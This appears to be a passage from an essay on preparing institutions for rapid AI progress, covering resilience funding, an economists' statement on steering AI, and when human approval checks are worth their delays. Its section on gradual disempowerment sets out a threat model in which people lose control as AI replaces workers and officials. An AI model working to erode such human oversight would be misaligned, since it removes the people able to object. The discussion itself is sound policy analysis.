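Developers could also change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to AI. They argue that the order in which AI applications appear is not fixed, because companies choose which projects to fund. They propose starting early on AI that checks arguments, makes forecasts and advises officials, so that these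 tools are ready when decisions have to be made quickly.

Preventing software flaws reduces risk without adding to the backlog of patches. Google, for example, began writing more of the new code for Android, its phone operating system, in programming languages that prevent common memory-handling mistakes. These mistakes fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, even though Google left most of the old code in place.

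Funding for protection is growing from a low level. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. The foundation plans to support cybersecurity for organisations with few resources, and defences against many diseases, such as systems that clean indoor air. It expects to spend $25 billion over the coming years, but that sum also covers research on curing diseases. The resilience grants equal about three cents for every $100 the largest technology companies invested in 2025.

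Protective technologies can have slow steps too. AI might design a better air filter in an afternoon, but people would still have to manufacture it and install it in thousands of schools. Funders can therefore achieve more by starting early on filters than on software that companies could install in a week.

### Preparing before the need is clear

MacAskill and Moorhouse think only some preparations are worth making in advance. If AI will soon speed up the search for new medicines, for example, searching harder without it now achieves little. Preparing institutions early is more useful, because AI may not make it much faster to negotiate a treaty or train officials. If technology sped up tenfold while people stayed the same, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

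One suggestion is to let civil servants use the best AI models. In March 2025, officials doing sensitive work in the US and UK could not easily use publicly available models. Governments could change their purchasing and security rules and begin training staff before an emergency.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a broader appeal, a statement dated 13 July 2026 and organised by Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed it, and the number of signatories was approaching 2,000 within days. The statement warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI towards complementing people.

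The statement names no particular policy, which helped it attract signatories from the political left and right. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing. He was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine, and said the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Daron Acemoglu, who signed the statement, argued that steering is necessary because the pursuit of artificial general intelligence amounts to a plan to push people out of meaningful work.

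The organisers admit to considerable uncertainty. Korinek told Lichtenberg (2026) that "we are driving in the fog". In a Wall Street Journal survey the month before, eight of 16 leading economists expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected a loss and three a gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

Cochrane's objection is strong against governments choosing which kinds of AI to build, but much weaker against preparations that would be useful anyway, such as drills in running power stations manually. Governments also did eventually regulate steam engines. In 1852, after decades of boiler explosions on steamboats, the US Congress required boilers to be pressure-tested and engineers to be licensed. Waiting gave lawmakers better evidence about what to require, but many passengers died in the meantime.

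### Gradual disempowerment

The quickest way to speed up human-paced work is to give it to AI, but this also removes people who understood the work and could object to it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control of its future through many such changes, without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Once AI can do the work and produce most of the income, they need people less.

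Suppose a country's companies replace their staff with AI to keep up with foreign competitors. The government then collects most of its taxes from a few AI companies and gives their wishes more weight. It also replaces civil servants with AI, so they can no longer delay an unjust order or resign in protest. People still vote, but the companies with most of the money can influence what voters read and which laws politicians propose. Each change may seem sensible to those who make it, and reversing only one would have serious drawbacks.

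Australia has already taken one of these steps on a small scale. From 2015 its government automated the search for people who had been overpaid benefits, replacing manual checks by staff. The system assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, so it often demanded money from people with irregular work who owed nothing. The government eventually refunded or cancelled more than A$1.7 billion of unlawful debts. Some employees had warned that the calculations were wrong, but managers did not stop the scheme. Keeping people in a process therefore protects others only if someone acts on their objections.

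Handing over this work could also turn a partial takeoff into a full one. In the weak-link model, the ceiling on output rises steeply as fewer tasks need people. The tasks that hold back growth also give people bargaining power, so a policy that removes these bottlenecks quickly may speed up growth but weaken that power. How long people will have it depends partly on how long the gap will last, which is disputed.

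People can lose economic importance without losing influence. Retired people in democracies do little paid work but have considerable political power. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains democratic, whereas some other oil-rich states largely ignore what their citizens want. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, which supports the case for strengthening institutions early. Still, nobody has seen an economy that hardly needs human labour, so these comparisons are only a rough guide. Kulveit and colleagues have identified a plausible danger but have not established how likely it is.

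### Which human checks are worth keeping?

Human checks can also add little beyond delay. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly when the AI was better than the person. Kapoor and colleagues, who generally defend institutions, criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They say slowing change can provide valuable time but holds back progress when preserving the status quo becomes the goal.

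Independent checks can catch problems that developers miss. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. An independent hospital trial before its wide release would have taken longer, but it could have revealed these failures.

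Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, writes that some approval steps exist for good reason and others are just habit. A rough test is whether

cases corrected × harm avoided in each > cases checked × cost of waiting for each.

Suppose an office reviews 1,000 repairs a year, and waiting for each review costs $5,000, or $5 million in total. If reviewers stop ten repairs that would each have caused $2 million of damage, they save $20 million, and the office should keep the reviews. If they stop only one, the reviews cost more than they save. The office might then review only the riskiest fifth of repairs, which would cut the cost of waiting to $1 million.

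Managers can measure how much a check catches by planting known faults. In 2015, US investigators posing as passengers got mock weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, so long queues had not guaranteed good screening. A count of caught faults can still undervalue a check, because people may do more careful work when they know someone will look at it. It may also miss a disaster that the check prevents once in fifty years. Some further questions help:

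| Question | The delay is probably protective if | The delay is probably waste if |
|---|---|---|
| What happens during the wait? | Evidence appears, such as side effects | The application sits in a queue |
| Can people undo a mistake? | Only slowly or not at all | Quickly and cheaply |
| Who could object? | People who would bear the harm | Nobody outside the office |

Many processes contain both kinds of delay, and reformers can remove one without the other. In March 2020 British researchers started RECOVERY, a trial of Covid-19 treatments in ordinary hospitals. They assigned patients to treatments at random, as a careful trial requires, but cut the paperwork to short online forms. Within about 100 days they found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They also found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing,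 did not save lives. They could not have known this without a comparison group.
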